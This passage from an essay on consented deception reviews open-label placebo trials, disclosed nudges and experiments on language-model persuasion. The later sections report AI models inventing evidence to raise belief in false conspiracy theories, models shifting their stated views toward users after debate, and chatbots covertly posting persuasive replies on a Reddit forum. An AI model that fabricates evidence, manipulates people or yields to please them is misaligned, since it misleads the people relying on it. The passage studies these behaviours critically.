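| Patients reporting adequate relief | 22 of 37 (59%) | 15 of 43 (35%) |
| Average fall in symptom severity (500-point scale) | 92 | 46 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in quality of life was not. The patients seem to have believed what the staff told them. Of the 29 who answered a question about what was in the pills, 16 said sugar, flour or calcium, and six answered "nothing". Five didn't know, and only one thought the pills might contain a test medication.

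### How large the effect is

Trials measure pain, fatigue and anxiety on different scales, so researchers need a common unit to combine the results. They usually use the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In the irritable bowel trial, the average ratings differed by 1.1 points and the standard deviation was about 1.4, so the standardized mean difference was 0.79.

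This number is easier to understand if we compare two people picked at random, one treated and one untreated. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread and the standardized mean difference is *d*, the treated person does better with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 50% when there is no effect and about 71% when the effect is 0.79.

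Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, have given successively smaller estimates of the effect of placebos that people know are placebos. They are *Effects of placebos without deception compared with no treatment* (Charlesworth and colleagues, 2017), *Effects of open-label placebos in clinical trials* (von Wernsdorff, Loef and colleagues, 2021), and *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025).

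| | Evidence | Standardized mean difference | Chance that a treated person does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlesworth and colleagues | 5 trials, 260 people | 0.88 | 73% |
| von Wernsdorff and colleagues | 11 trials | 0.72 | 69% |
| Fendel and colleagues | 63 comparisons, 4,554 people | 0.35 | 60% |

Part of the fall is due to a change in participants. The two earlier analyses covered only clinical trials, whereas most of the comparisons in the 2025 analysis involved people without a diagnosed condition, who had less room to improve. The average effect was 0.29 for these people and 0.47 for patients. But 0.47 is still only about half the original estimate. Fendel and colleagues suggest that researchers published successful trials before unsuccessful ones, and that the early trials may have been less careful. When von Wernsdorff and colleagues left out the trials with a high risk of bias,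 their estimate fell to 0.49.

The best current estimate of the effect in patients is a little under half a standard deviation, which would mean that a treated patient does better than one in the control group about 63% of the time. That is a useful effect for a pill with no drug in it, but much smaller than the effects found in the first trials. Most of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, and small trials tend to report larger effects than big ones.

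### Feeling better and being better

Open-label placebos clearly affect what people report, but whether they affect anything else is much less clear. In the 2025 analysis, the effect was 0.39 on self-reported outcomes and 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.29) on objective outcomes, such as physiological measurements and behaviour. *Open-label placebos* (Spille, Fendel and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar gap in experiments with non-clinical samples, where the effect was 0.43 on self-reported outcomes and −0.02 on objective ones.

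Ordinary placebos show a similar gap. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes an asthma trial that measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. The drug albuterol improved this by about 20%, compared with about 7.5% for each of a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment. Yet patients reported almost as much relief from the placebo inhaler (45%) and the sham acupuncture (46%) as from the drug (50%), and far less from no treatment (21%).

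A placebo that makes patients feel better gives people with irritable bowel syndrome most of what they want, but it can be dangerous for people with asthma, who may feel fine and not use an inhaler that works. Telling asthma patients that they have a placebo inhaler at least gives them a reason not to rely on it.

Knowing which group they are in may also bias patients' self-reports. In an ordinary drug trial, patients don't know whether they have received the drug or the placebo, so their hopes should affect both groups equally. Researchers can't hide this in an open-label placebo trial, because patients have to know they are getting the placebo. Those patients may give generous ratings to please a kind doctor, while patients who get nothing may feel let down. In the irritable bowel trial, nine of the 38 untreated patients who answered the question reported at least a little disappointment.

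The World Economic Forum's *Placebos can work even when patients know what they are* (2017) acknowledges this problem but replies that bias can't explain why the trials were consistently positive. Consistency is weak evidence here, because if every trial has the same bias, they will all err in the same direction. Fendel and colleagues had to relax the standard scoring system for risk of bias because otherwise every trial would have received the worst rating. Under the relaxed rules, two of the 60 trials were rated low risk.

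A few experiments partly avoid the problem by giving the control group the same treatment with a different explanation, such as a technical reason for using a nasal spray that doesn't mention feeling better. In seven such comparisons, the open-label placebo still had an effect of 0.50, so the benefit probably doesn't come only from the pleasure of receiving something. But people who hear that a spray may cheer them up can still guess what the experimenter hopes they will report.

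Some of the best evidence of a physical effect comes from *Open-label placebos reduce hair cortisol concentrations and psychological distress* (Liedtke, Schaefer and Enge, 2026), a study of 134 university students preparing for an oral exam. For four weeks, 66 randomly chosen students took two placebo pills a day. The researchers measured cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, in the centimetre of hair nearest the scalp, which takes about a month to grow. Cortisol fell slightly in the placebo group and rose slightly in the other group (p = 0.03). The placebo group also reported less distress.

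Liedtke and colleagues add that the pills improved exam grades, because students who took them felt less distressed just before the exam and less distressed students did better. However, the two groups' grades did not differ significantly overall.

In *Dispositional optimism and open‐label placebo responses in hair cortisol concentrations* (2026), the same team analyzed the trial's full sample of 202 students and again found lower cortisol in the placebo group. The sample includes the students from the first paper, so this isn't an independent replication. Changes in a student's cortisol had almost no correlation with changes in her distress (r = −0.01), so if the pills reduced both, they apparently didn't reduce one by reducing the other.

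*The effect of open-label placebo on anxiety, cortisol, and pain levels* describes a smaller, less encouraging trial of 47 children and teenagers who were about to have blood drawn. Some watched a video about a placebo juice and then drank it. The juice had no significant effect on their pain, anxiety or salivary cortisol.

### Comparisons with hidden placebos

Even a modest effect from open-label placebos, which patients know are placebos, would weaken the case for deception if lying worked no better. A later trial on irritable bowel syndrome compared them with double-blind placebos, where neither patients nor staff know who is getting a placebo. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the two kinds did not differ in how much they improved symptoms, and the open-label pills did significantly better than no pills. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Deception is not necessary for the placebo effect,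 finds new study* reports that about 70% of patients in each placebo group improved, as did 54% of those given no pills. About 30% of each placebo group had a large improvement of 150 points, compared with 12% of those without pills.

But a double-blind placebo is not quite a lie, because patients in such trials normally know that they may be taking a placebo. A doctor who calls a sugar pill medicine gives the patient no reason to doubt it. The trial therefore shows that patients who knew they were taking a placebo did no worse than patients who were unsure, but it leaves open whether patients would have done better if they had been certain they were taking a drug.

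Some people would rather not know. *Would You Take an Open-Label Placebo Pill* cites a study by Haas and colleagues in which members of the public found deceptive placebos more credible than open ones and said they would prefer to receive them. This is a problem for the view that an honest alternative makes consent to deception pointless. A patient could know that honest pills exist and still ask her doctor for a deceptive one, as Chloe might.

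The patients in *Placebo acceptability in chronic pain patients* rated how much trust they would lose after a placebo treatment, from 0 (none) to 10 (all of it). If the placebo hadn't helped, the median was 9 for a hidden placebo and 3 for an open one. If they had improved, it was 6 for a hidden placebo and 2 for an open one. Since placebos often fail, a doctor who hides one risks losing much of a patient's trust for a benefit that an open placebo might also provide.

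### Why an honest placebo might work

The most obvious explanation is that patients expect the pill to help. They hear that it may help, hope that it will, and notice their good days more than their bad ones. If this is right, what patients are told about the pill should matter more than the pill itself.

The evidence mostly supports this. In the 2025 analysis, placebos had an effect of 0.38 with an encouraging explanation and 0.11 without one. But only eight comparisons lacked the explanation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Buergler, Sezer and colleagues (2023), in *The roles of expectation, comparator, administration route, and population*, also concluded that positive expectations were important.

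Individual trials have had conflicting results. Frey Nascimento, Gaab and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of open-label placebos for premenstrual syndrome*, found that placebos given without the explanation did no better than usual care. *Optimizing the therapeutic potential in clinical settings* describes an experiment on patients with fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. Their pain fell over time after positive instructions and rose after neutral ones. But Schaefer, Sahin and Berstecher (2018), in *Why do open-label placebos work?*, gave placebos to people with allergies and found that raising their expectations made no difference to their symptoms. That trial had only 46 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

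The results of the 2026 cortisol trial are harder to explain by expectation. Students in the placebo group rated how much they expected the pills to reduce their tension at an average of only 28 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who expected more did not benefit more.

A second explanation is conditioning. Most people have taken many pills that worked, so their bodies may have learned to respond to taking a pill, whatever they know about its contents. Researchers can also create this association deliberately. *Justice for Placebo* describes a trial by Belcher and colleagues with 131 patients who were starting methadone treatment for opioid addiction. After a short talk about the placebo effect, some of them took an open-label placebo alongside the methadone for 90 days. They ended up on similar methadone doses to the other patients, but significantly more of them stayed in treatment. This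 result is about what people did, whereas most of the results above are about how people said they felt. The talk or the extra attention could also have encouraged patients to stay, so the trial doesn't prove that conditioning was responsible.

Other researchers emphasize the ritual of taking a pill. Kleine‐Borgmann, Schmidt and Bingel (2026), in *Beyond concealment*, suggest that taking a pill in the care of a sympathetic and credible clinician may activate people's own ways of regulating their symptoms. Schienle and Kogler (2024), in *Reducing Emotional Distress with Open-Label Placebos*, tested whether swallowing something is essential. They showed unpleasant pictures to 183 people. One group swallowed a placebo in the usual way, another swallowed it following detailed instructions about each movement, and a third only imagined taking a pill. A fourth group took no placebo and tried to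 think about the pictures differently. All four groups reported similar feelings, which suggests swallowing adds little. But there was no group that did nothing to feel better, so we can't know from this experiment whether any of the methods worked.

*Placebos as a Source of Agency* also mentions predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts what the body will feel and that the prediction partly shapes the feeling. Such a prediction could rest on years of experience with pills and change very little when a doctor says that this one contains no drug.

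These explanations differ in how much they involve the patient's reasoning. If the pill works because she has heard evidence that it may help, her assessment of that evidence plays a part. If it works by conditioning, it bypasses her reasoning, and her opinion of the evidence doesn't matter. Most people would not object to the pill on that ground, because she knows what it is, chose to take it, and can stop at any time. This fits the fourth view better than the third, since her agreement and her control over the treatment, as well as her knowledge, seem to make it acceptable.

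### Whether the explanation is misleading

Since the pill seems to need an encouraging talk, a doctor could be honest about the pill and still mislead the patient in the talk. Kaptchuk and colleagues told their patients that placebo pills had been found in rigorous clinical tests to set off significant "self-healing processes". A patient could easily have concluded that researchers had already shown that placebos work even when patients know what they are taking. But at the time, nearly all of this testing had involved people who didn't know they were taking a placebo. Kaptchuk and colleagues were running their trial because they knew of no earlier randomized trial that had compared open-label placebos with no treatment.

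This resembles the case of a man who truthfully says he is going to Pinsk so that his acquaintance will think he is going to Minsk, except that he intends the mistake and there is no sign that the researchers did. But they did choose a positive framing to get the strongest placebo response, and people who choose words for their effect have to be especially careful about what those words imply.

Von Wernsdorff and colleagues collected the explanations used in the clinical trials, and some are much more careful than others. One team told patients with depression that placebos are roughly 80% as effective as antidepressants in randomized trials where patients don't know what they are taking. Another told children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that the pill had no drug in it, but called it a "Dose Extender". A child could understand that the pill had no drug in it and still take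 the name to mean that it would work.

Pan and colleagues gave the most candid explanation, in a trial on menopausal hot flushes. They told women that participants in the earlier drug trials had not known whether they were taking a placebo, and that a few studies had found benefits from placebos given without deception. They said they didn't know whether such placebos could reduce hot flushes, but encouraged the women to "give it a try".

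A doctor today could go further and say that people who take these pills report feeling somewhat better than people who take nothing, that physical measurements mostly don't change, and that nobody is sure how much of the difference comes from the pill. This would meet any reasonable standard of disclosure, but it is uncertain whether the pill would still work. The trials without an encouraging explanation had disappointing results, but giving no encouragement is different from giving accurate, moderately hopeful information.

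If open-label placebos worked only when patients were given an exaggerated explanation, they would still depend on deception. Patients would know the pill was a placebo but be misled about what it could do. Their consent would then be weak in the same way Ben's would be if the company lied to him about how well guilt trips work.

### Nudges that people know about

Experiments on nudges are closer to Ben's case than placebo studies are, because he wants his app to change what he does, not just how he feels. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states which medical treatments someone would want if they were too ill to say. Some answers were already selected. The researchers told some participants about these defaults beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them revise their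 answers. The defaults still influenced people's choices.

Nobody's medical care depended on those forms, so participants had little reason to resist. Kroese, Marchiori and de Ridder (2016), in *Nudging healthy food choices*, tried a nudge on real customers at snack shops in railway stations. One shop moved healthy food to the cash register, and another did the same but put up a sign explaining why. Both sold more healthy food than a shop that had changed nothing, and the sign made no difference to sales. (None of this reduced sales of unhealthy food, so some customers may simply have bought more.)

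Parmer's account of nudges makes these results less surprising. If people keep a default because they don't know enough to choose for themselves, telling them that it is a default doesn't give them the missing knowledge. Ben would probably keep the beginner's training plan even if the app told him that it had selected the plan for him. But he would have a good reason to change the automatic renewal setting if the app told him that it had selected that setting because many people forget to cancel. The effect of disclosure should therefore depend on what it reveals, and a sign announcing a purpose that customers already share is a very weak test of whether disclosure reduces influence.

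These results also weaken the claim that disclosure protects people. Susser and colleagues care about hidden influence because people can take an influence into account if they notice it. If a disclosed nudge works as well as a secret one, people either noticed it and were happy to go along, noticed it and failed to resist, or never read the disclosure. Sales figures don't show which. A company that finds its tactics work just as well when disclosed has no excuse for hiding them, but it hasn't shown that it no longer needs its users' permission.

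### Influence that depends on a false belief

Disclosing a fact leaves an influence intact only if the influence didn't depend on hiding that fact. For a placebo to help a patient with irritable bowel syndrome, she may only need to think that taking it could help, and she can still think so after her doctor tells her it contains no drug. Similarly, Ben's app can tell him that it praises everyone's first run extravagantly, and he may still enjoy the praise.

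The message that his friends have all been out running this morning, however, won't motivate him if the app also tells him that it is made up. The balanced placebo design has the same problem, because some people have to believe that a sugar pill is a drug. Open-label placebos are no substitute, because they test whether a placebo works when people know they are taking one.

This affects the usual rule that researchers may deceive people only if no honest method would work. A doctor who wants to relieve a patient's symptoms now has an honest method to try first, and would need some evidence that it had failed or would fail before deceiving the patient. Dev's researchers may not have to lie about the cream if they want to know whether it can make people feel less pain, but if they are studying the effects of a particular false belief, they can't avoid producing it.

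Chloe has an option that the researchers lack, because she wants to keep going, and a false belief is only one way to achieve that. She could ask her assistant for encouragement that is labelled as such and contains no information about the state of the project. The assistant could then keep all its progress reports true. Trials of pills can't establish that labelled encouragement would work on her, but she could easily try it before asking for lies.

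Open-label encouragement may not be enough. On a bad Thursday, she may want to believe that her prototype works more than she wants to be cheered up. An open-label message to that effect would tell her both that the prototype has passed its tests and that it hasn't.

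## Does requested persuasion by a language model work through reasons?

Ana's request to be argued out of a conspiracy theory is easier to grant openly than Chloe's, because Ana can know exactly what the language model is doing and still find its arguments good. If those arguments change her mind, the persuasion is rational.

But a chatbot might also change her mind by flattering her, wearing her down, or sounding confident. One test is to remove the reasons. If people still change their minds, the reasons weren't responsible. Another is to replace good reasons with false ones. If people change their minds just as much, they are responding to anything that looks like a reason. Researchers have run both tests, with quite different results.

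### Taking away the facts

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that short conversations with a language model substantially weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Many psychologists had assumed that counterevidence does little to change such beliefs. However, the researchers had told participants that the AI was neutral, so participants might have been deferring to an apparently impartial authority.

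Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out which part of the conversation mattered. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model summarized the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. After three rounds of conversation with an AI that argued against the theory, the participant rated the same sentence again.

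The first experiment, with 1,290 people and the model GPT-4, changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI has instructions to be brief | 13.8 |
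| AI has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the baseline. In that version, the AI still told people it thought their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, the AI used its first message to ask the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11.

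In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who had the ordinary conversation and by 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something irrelevant, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Persuasion without facts therefore seems to have lowered belief only slightly more than an irrelevant conversation did, although the comparison is rough because it crosses two experiments. A third group read a single message tailored to their theory instead of having a conversation, and their belief fell by 11.8 points, so the AI can't have succeeded mainly by wearing people down.

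The version without facts is also evidence against simple deference. If people had changed their minds merely because an AI disagreed, they should also have done so when it gave no evidence. This isn't conclusive, because an AI that offers no evidence may seem less authoritative. The instruction also removed facts, sources and precise details together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered most.

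People's own explanations fit the same pattern. Most participants whose belief had fallen said that facts, evidence and logic had persuaded them, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But most people didn't abandon their theory. In the ordinary conversations, 16.5% of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it in the first experiment, and 23% did in the second.

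### Knowing the aim and asking for it

Ana differs from most of these participants because she knows that the model is trying to change her mind. She is most like the group that the researchers told about the AI's aim, whose belief fell by 9.1 points. Costello, Pennycook and Rand conclude that the AI doesn't need to seem neutral to be persuasive.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The group had only 132 people, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. After adjustment for people's initial beliefs, the 95% interval runs from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more, so disclosure could have reduced the effect by a third without the researchers noticing. They also told this group, like everyone else, that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", so they hadn't really removed its apparent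 neutrality.

No one in the group had asked for persuasion either. They had signed up for a study without knowing that it was about conspiracy theories, and then learned that an AI would try to talk them out of one. Ana asked to be challenged and chose which belief. She may listen more willingly than they did, since she already has doubts. In data from the 2024 experiments, people who scored higher on a test of willingness to revise their beliefs changed their minds more, by about 3.7 points for each standard deviation. But they took the test 12 days after the conversation, so some may have rated themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds.

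### Replacing the facts with false ones

People's responsiveness to factual claims protects them only if they can tell true claims from false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false.

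The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the first, the researchers gave a version without its usual safeguards permission to invent evidence. In the second, they gave the ordinary version the same permission. In the third, they told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Belief when AI argues for the theory | False claims | Belief when AI argues against it | False claims |
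|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, may invent evidence | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Ordinary version, may invent evidence | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Ordinary version, must be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

When allowed to invent evidence, the AI raised belief about as much as it lowered it. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supported the claim with fabricated evidence.

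The participants had agreed to a consent form warning that some of the information might be inaccurate, which is a weak form of authorized deception. The warning clearly didn't make them immune, but the study had no group without it, so we can't rule out that it helped a little.

The truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. People were also more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. The proportion who would probably share a post supporting their theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by no more than about 9 points with any model after the AI argued for it. People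 may hold a new belief more loosely than their ratings suggest, or they may worry about looking foolish.

Still, for private belief, the second test went much worse than the first. People needed something that looked like evidence before they changed their minds, but false evidence worked nearly as well as true evidence. Such influence depends on people's assessment of what the AI tells them, so it doesn't bypass reason as conditioning does. But it exploits their inability to check most of what they are told, as ordinary lies do, and Ana's permission doesn't cover lies.

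### What Ana gives up by insisting on the truth

The results suggest that honesty would make Ana's model only slightly less persuasive, if at all. When the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, instructing it to be accurate did not make it significantly less effective. The ordinary version made few false claims when it argued against the theories, even though it was allowed to invent evidence, presumably because it had plenty of true claims available.

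The same instruction made the AI much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. In 15% of these conversations, it failed to argue for the theory, often because it began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was allowed to invent evidence.

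This matters because Ana only suspects that she is wrong. Some conspiracies are real, and if hers is, she presumably doesn't want the model to talk her out of believing in it. A model allowed to use any effective argument might do so anyway, while one that has to be accurate would be more likely to run out of arguments and tell her so. The experiments can't confirm this directly, because so few of the theories were true. But the AI had difficulty promoting false theories when it had to be accurate, which suggests that the same requirement would also make it harder for the AI to argue against true ones.

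However, an AI instructed to use only true statements can still mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues looked separately at the most accurate quarter of conversations in which the AI promoted a theory. These conversations raised belief in the theory by about 11 points in the experiments where the AI could invent evidence, and by 5 points when it was instructed to be accurate.

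So Ana should ask for more than true sentences. She has agreed to hear one side, which always leaves things out, but she can ask the model not to omit anything that would change how she understood a fact it had given her. For example, if it tells her that an official inquiry rejected her theory, it should also tell her that a later inquiry reopened the question.

Models also differ in whether they follow instructions to persuade. The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models at the time, all of which had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for the theory. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points, because it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%.

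When the three systems argued for a theory, Claude raised belief the most, even though it had the smallest share of false claims (about 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini). A comparison of only three systems proves little about how false claims affect persuasion in general, but it suggests that persuading by "whatever works" need not mean making up as much as possible.

### How the conversation feels

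The participants' ratings suggest that Ana might not notice if the model misled her, even if she thinks she would. In the first experiment, people who talked to the misleading AI gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.1 for the AI that argued against their theory. They also rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and found it no more biased. Their trust in AI rose more than the other group's.

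All the participants had chosen a theory they found partly credible, so the misleading AI agreed with their suspicions while the other AI challenged them. Agreement is usually more pleasant, so the result doesn't mean that people prefer lies. But this preference for agreement makes Ana's problem worse. A model that did what she asked would have to contradict her, while one that assured her she had been right might seem better informed and more helpful. She can't tell from how the conversation feels whether the model has followed her request.

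A correction can help. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants what had happened, and another AI rebutted the false claims from the conversation. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% confident about the chemicals ended at 10%.

Ana won't automatically get a debriefing like this, but she could give the conversation to a different model and ask it to check the claims. The result probably wouldn't be quite the same, because the AI that corrected participants had seen the original instructions to mislead them, and the researchers had already told participants that they had probably heard false claims. Being told this may account for part of the fall.

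### More information than anyone can check

The first of these experiments also shows why people can't easily protect themselves during the conversation. The AI made about 13 specific factual claims relevant to the theory in a typical conversation, and the median conversation lasted 5.2 minutes. At roughly one claim every 24 seconds, people had little time to look anything up.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this quantity is part of what makes AI persuasive. In three of the paper's experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. These debaters helped choose the issues, got about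 eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was not statistically significant.

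The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write each reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This may be consistent with *Just the Facts*, where halving the length of the AI's replies didn't make them less persuasive. The shorter replies still averaged nearly 200 words, almost four times as many as a debater's. An AI may become much more persuasive by writing more than a person can, but gain very little from writing even more than that.

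Persuading people with a large quantity of information may or may not respect their reasoning. Ten good arguments are better than two, so people who change their minds after hearing ten may be responding exactly as they should. Or they may be impressed by the number of arguments without having assessed any of them properly. Researchers could test this by padding the AI's replies with irrelevant or weak points and seeing whether the replies remained as persuasive.

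Without waiting for that experiment, Ana can ask for one argument at a time and check it before going on. The slowed AI still changed opinions about as much as the coached debaters did, so the model would probably be persuasive enough this way.

In a final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. The donors had not planned to give before they were asked. That result is less comfortable for Ben, who wants his app to change what he does, because it suggests that a coaching app may also be able to get him to do things he never asked for help with, such as upgrading his subscription.

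### Trusting the source

People can't check every claim, so they have to take some on trust, and this is often rational. A patient who believes her doctor about a drug is still using her own reason, because she has grounds for thinking that doctors know about drugs. But trust is a good guide only if the source is reliable.

Trust seems to affect how much an AI persuades people. In data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled from three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with about 2.1 more points of belief change. Even people with fairly low trust changed their beliefs by 10.7 points. In the experiments with misleading AI, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether toward the truth or toward falsehoods.

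Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found a similar pattern over a longer period. They had 770 Italian adults talk to an AI once a week for four weeks about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Trust in language models best predicted how much people said the conversations had changed their opinions. Participants' conviction in their original arguments mostly did not change.

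Carrillo and colleagues also ran an automated classifier for logical fallacies, which flagged 14.5% of the AI's messages and 17% of the participants'. These figures are rough because they depend on a translation from Italian and on how confident the researchers required the classifier to be before they counted a fallacy. They are still a reminder that an argument can be bad even if every statement in it is true. Ana could look up every date in an argument and may still not notice that one of its points is irrelevant.

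Most of this research measures people's beliefs before and after persuasion but provides little evidence of how those beliefs changed. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that researchers should also study whether people verify, question or defer to what an AI tells them. They read transcripts from the 2024 experiments and found that some people had rejected the AI as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

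Others became angry, and Wardle and colleagues worry that failed persuasion may strengthen the belief it targeted. Transcripts alone can't show whether this happened. Ana would have less reason to be angry, since she started the argument and can end it at any time.

### When the model gives way

A model can also fail Ana by not arguing hard enough. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans and assigned each one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some debated the question for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side. Others only read a statement of the opposing view and thought about it.

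People who debated the AI changed their opinions barely more than people who read the statement. The AI's position changed more than theirs did. After the debate, the researchers had the AI rate its own agreement with the position, given the conversation. Its rating had shifted by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, usually towards the participant's view. The shift was 1.5 points when the researchers had given it personal information about the participant.

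The AI gave way after about 40% of messages containing a logical argument, and about as often after emotional appeals or personal stories. If it had been weighing reasons, one might expect logical arguments to work better, although a personal story can also be good evidence.

Participants underestimated how much the debate narrowed the gap between their position and that of the standard version of the AI. The gap shrank by about 44% of the length of the scale, but when asked how similar the two positions had been at the beginning and the end, participants gave answers that implied a change of only about 29%.

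These people changed their minds much less than the conspiracy believers did, perhaps because the questions were less about facts. An engineer's report can answer a claim about how a building collapsed, but no document can settle whether schools should encourage GPS tracking. The models in the conspiracy experiments were also instructed much more forcefully to persuade. Ana's theory is about facts, so she can expect her model to push back more if she clearly asks it to, and newer models may give in less easily than GPT-4o did.

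A model that concedes too easily could leave Ana worse off than if she had never asked. She might think her theory had survived the best case against it, when the model had stopped making that case after her second reply. She would then have false confidence in her theory, even though nothing the model wrote about it was false.

She should ask the model to keep arguing, but to say which of her points change its assessment and why. It ought to concede when she makes a good point. If she asked it never to concede, it would be pushing her towards a conclusion regardless of the reasons.

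### People who ask to have their minds changed

None of these experiments tested a request like Ana's. Participants in the conspiracy experiments named the theory, but the researchers decided that an AI would argue about it. Researchers could study requested persuasion by inviting people to choose a belief they want an AI to challenge, and then randomly selecting only some of them to have that conversation. Comparing the two groups would show how much the conversation added to the doubts that had led people to ask.

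So far, the evidence is anecdotal. In TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about something I strongly believed*, the journalist Becca Caddy describes asking the chatbot to convince her that people should leave more decisions to AI. She used her own account, so it could use stored information about her. Its opening arguments were predictable, but then a question followed about whether the purpose of making decisions is to get the best outcome or to develop the person who makes them.

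Caddy took this question seriously. She noticed only later that it was the sort of question she finds compelling, because she has spent years writing about technology from a psychological and philosophical perspective. She came to appreciate how persuasive chatbots can be, but she didn't change her mind.

There is nothing wrong with choosing an argument to suit the listener. Good teachers do it, and the question Caddy heard was relevant to the issue whatever her interests were. But if the chatbot had picked it only because philosophical questions lower her guard, that would have been manipulation by Klenk's account, because the chatbot would have been careless about whether it was showing her a reason. Neither Caddy nor Ana could have told the difference from her side of the conversation.

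### What an invitation covers

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and ask other people to argue against it. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used chatbots to join in without telling members they were talking to AI. Wardle and colleagues call the research unethical because the researchers did not have permission and broke the forum's terms of use.

A defender of the experiment could say that the members got what they had asked for. If someone's opinion rests on a mistake, a chatbot that points out the mistake gives them a good reason to change their mind, just as a person would. There is some evidence that people respond similarly to both. *Just the Facts* cites a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues in which an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts whether people thought it was an AI or a human expert.

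This defence works only for arguments whose strength doesn't depend on who makes them. Suppose a member posts that hospitals should allow unlimited visitors, and gets a reply from someone who claims to be a nurse and describes what happened on her ward. The reply is persuasive largely because the member believes a nurse was there. If a language model wrote it, the nurse and her ward are invented, and the member has accepted a false story as evidence. A member who invites other people to draw on their experience hasn't given anyone permission to make it up.

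Even a chatbot that gave only sound arguments would have gone beyond what members had invited, which was persuasion from people who were following the forum's rules. Members had not agreed to take part in research, and they may not have wanted to spend time writing careful replies to a machine. Some would probably have agreed if asked, but the researchers made that decision for them by not asking, which is Um's objection to deceiving people and debriefing them later.

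Ana knows that she is talking to an AI, so she has no complaint of this kind. Her invitation covers only one theory, but the conversation may also affect her other beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that when an AI changed people's belief in one conspiracy theory, their belief in others it hadn't discussed tended to move in the same direction. If Ana gives up her theory and then starts to doubt similar ones, she is drawing her own conclusions, and the model has done only what she asked. If the model responds to her wavering by turning the conversation to how she should vote, it needs a new invitation.

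## Who decides when a person later objects?

Ana can end her conversation with the language model by closing the window, but Ben has tried to give up that option. On Sunday evening he tells his coaching app, "Do not let me quit." On Monday evening it is raining, and when the app tells him to put his shoes on, he types "Stop." Ben has given the app two instructions, and it can't follow both.
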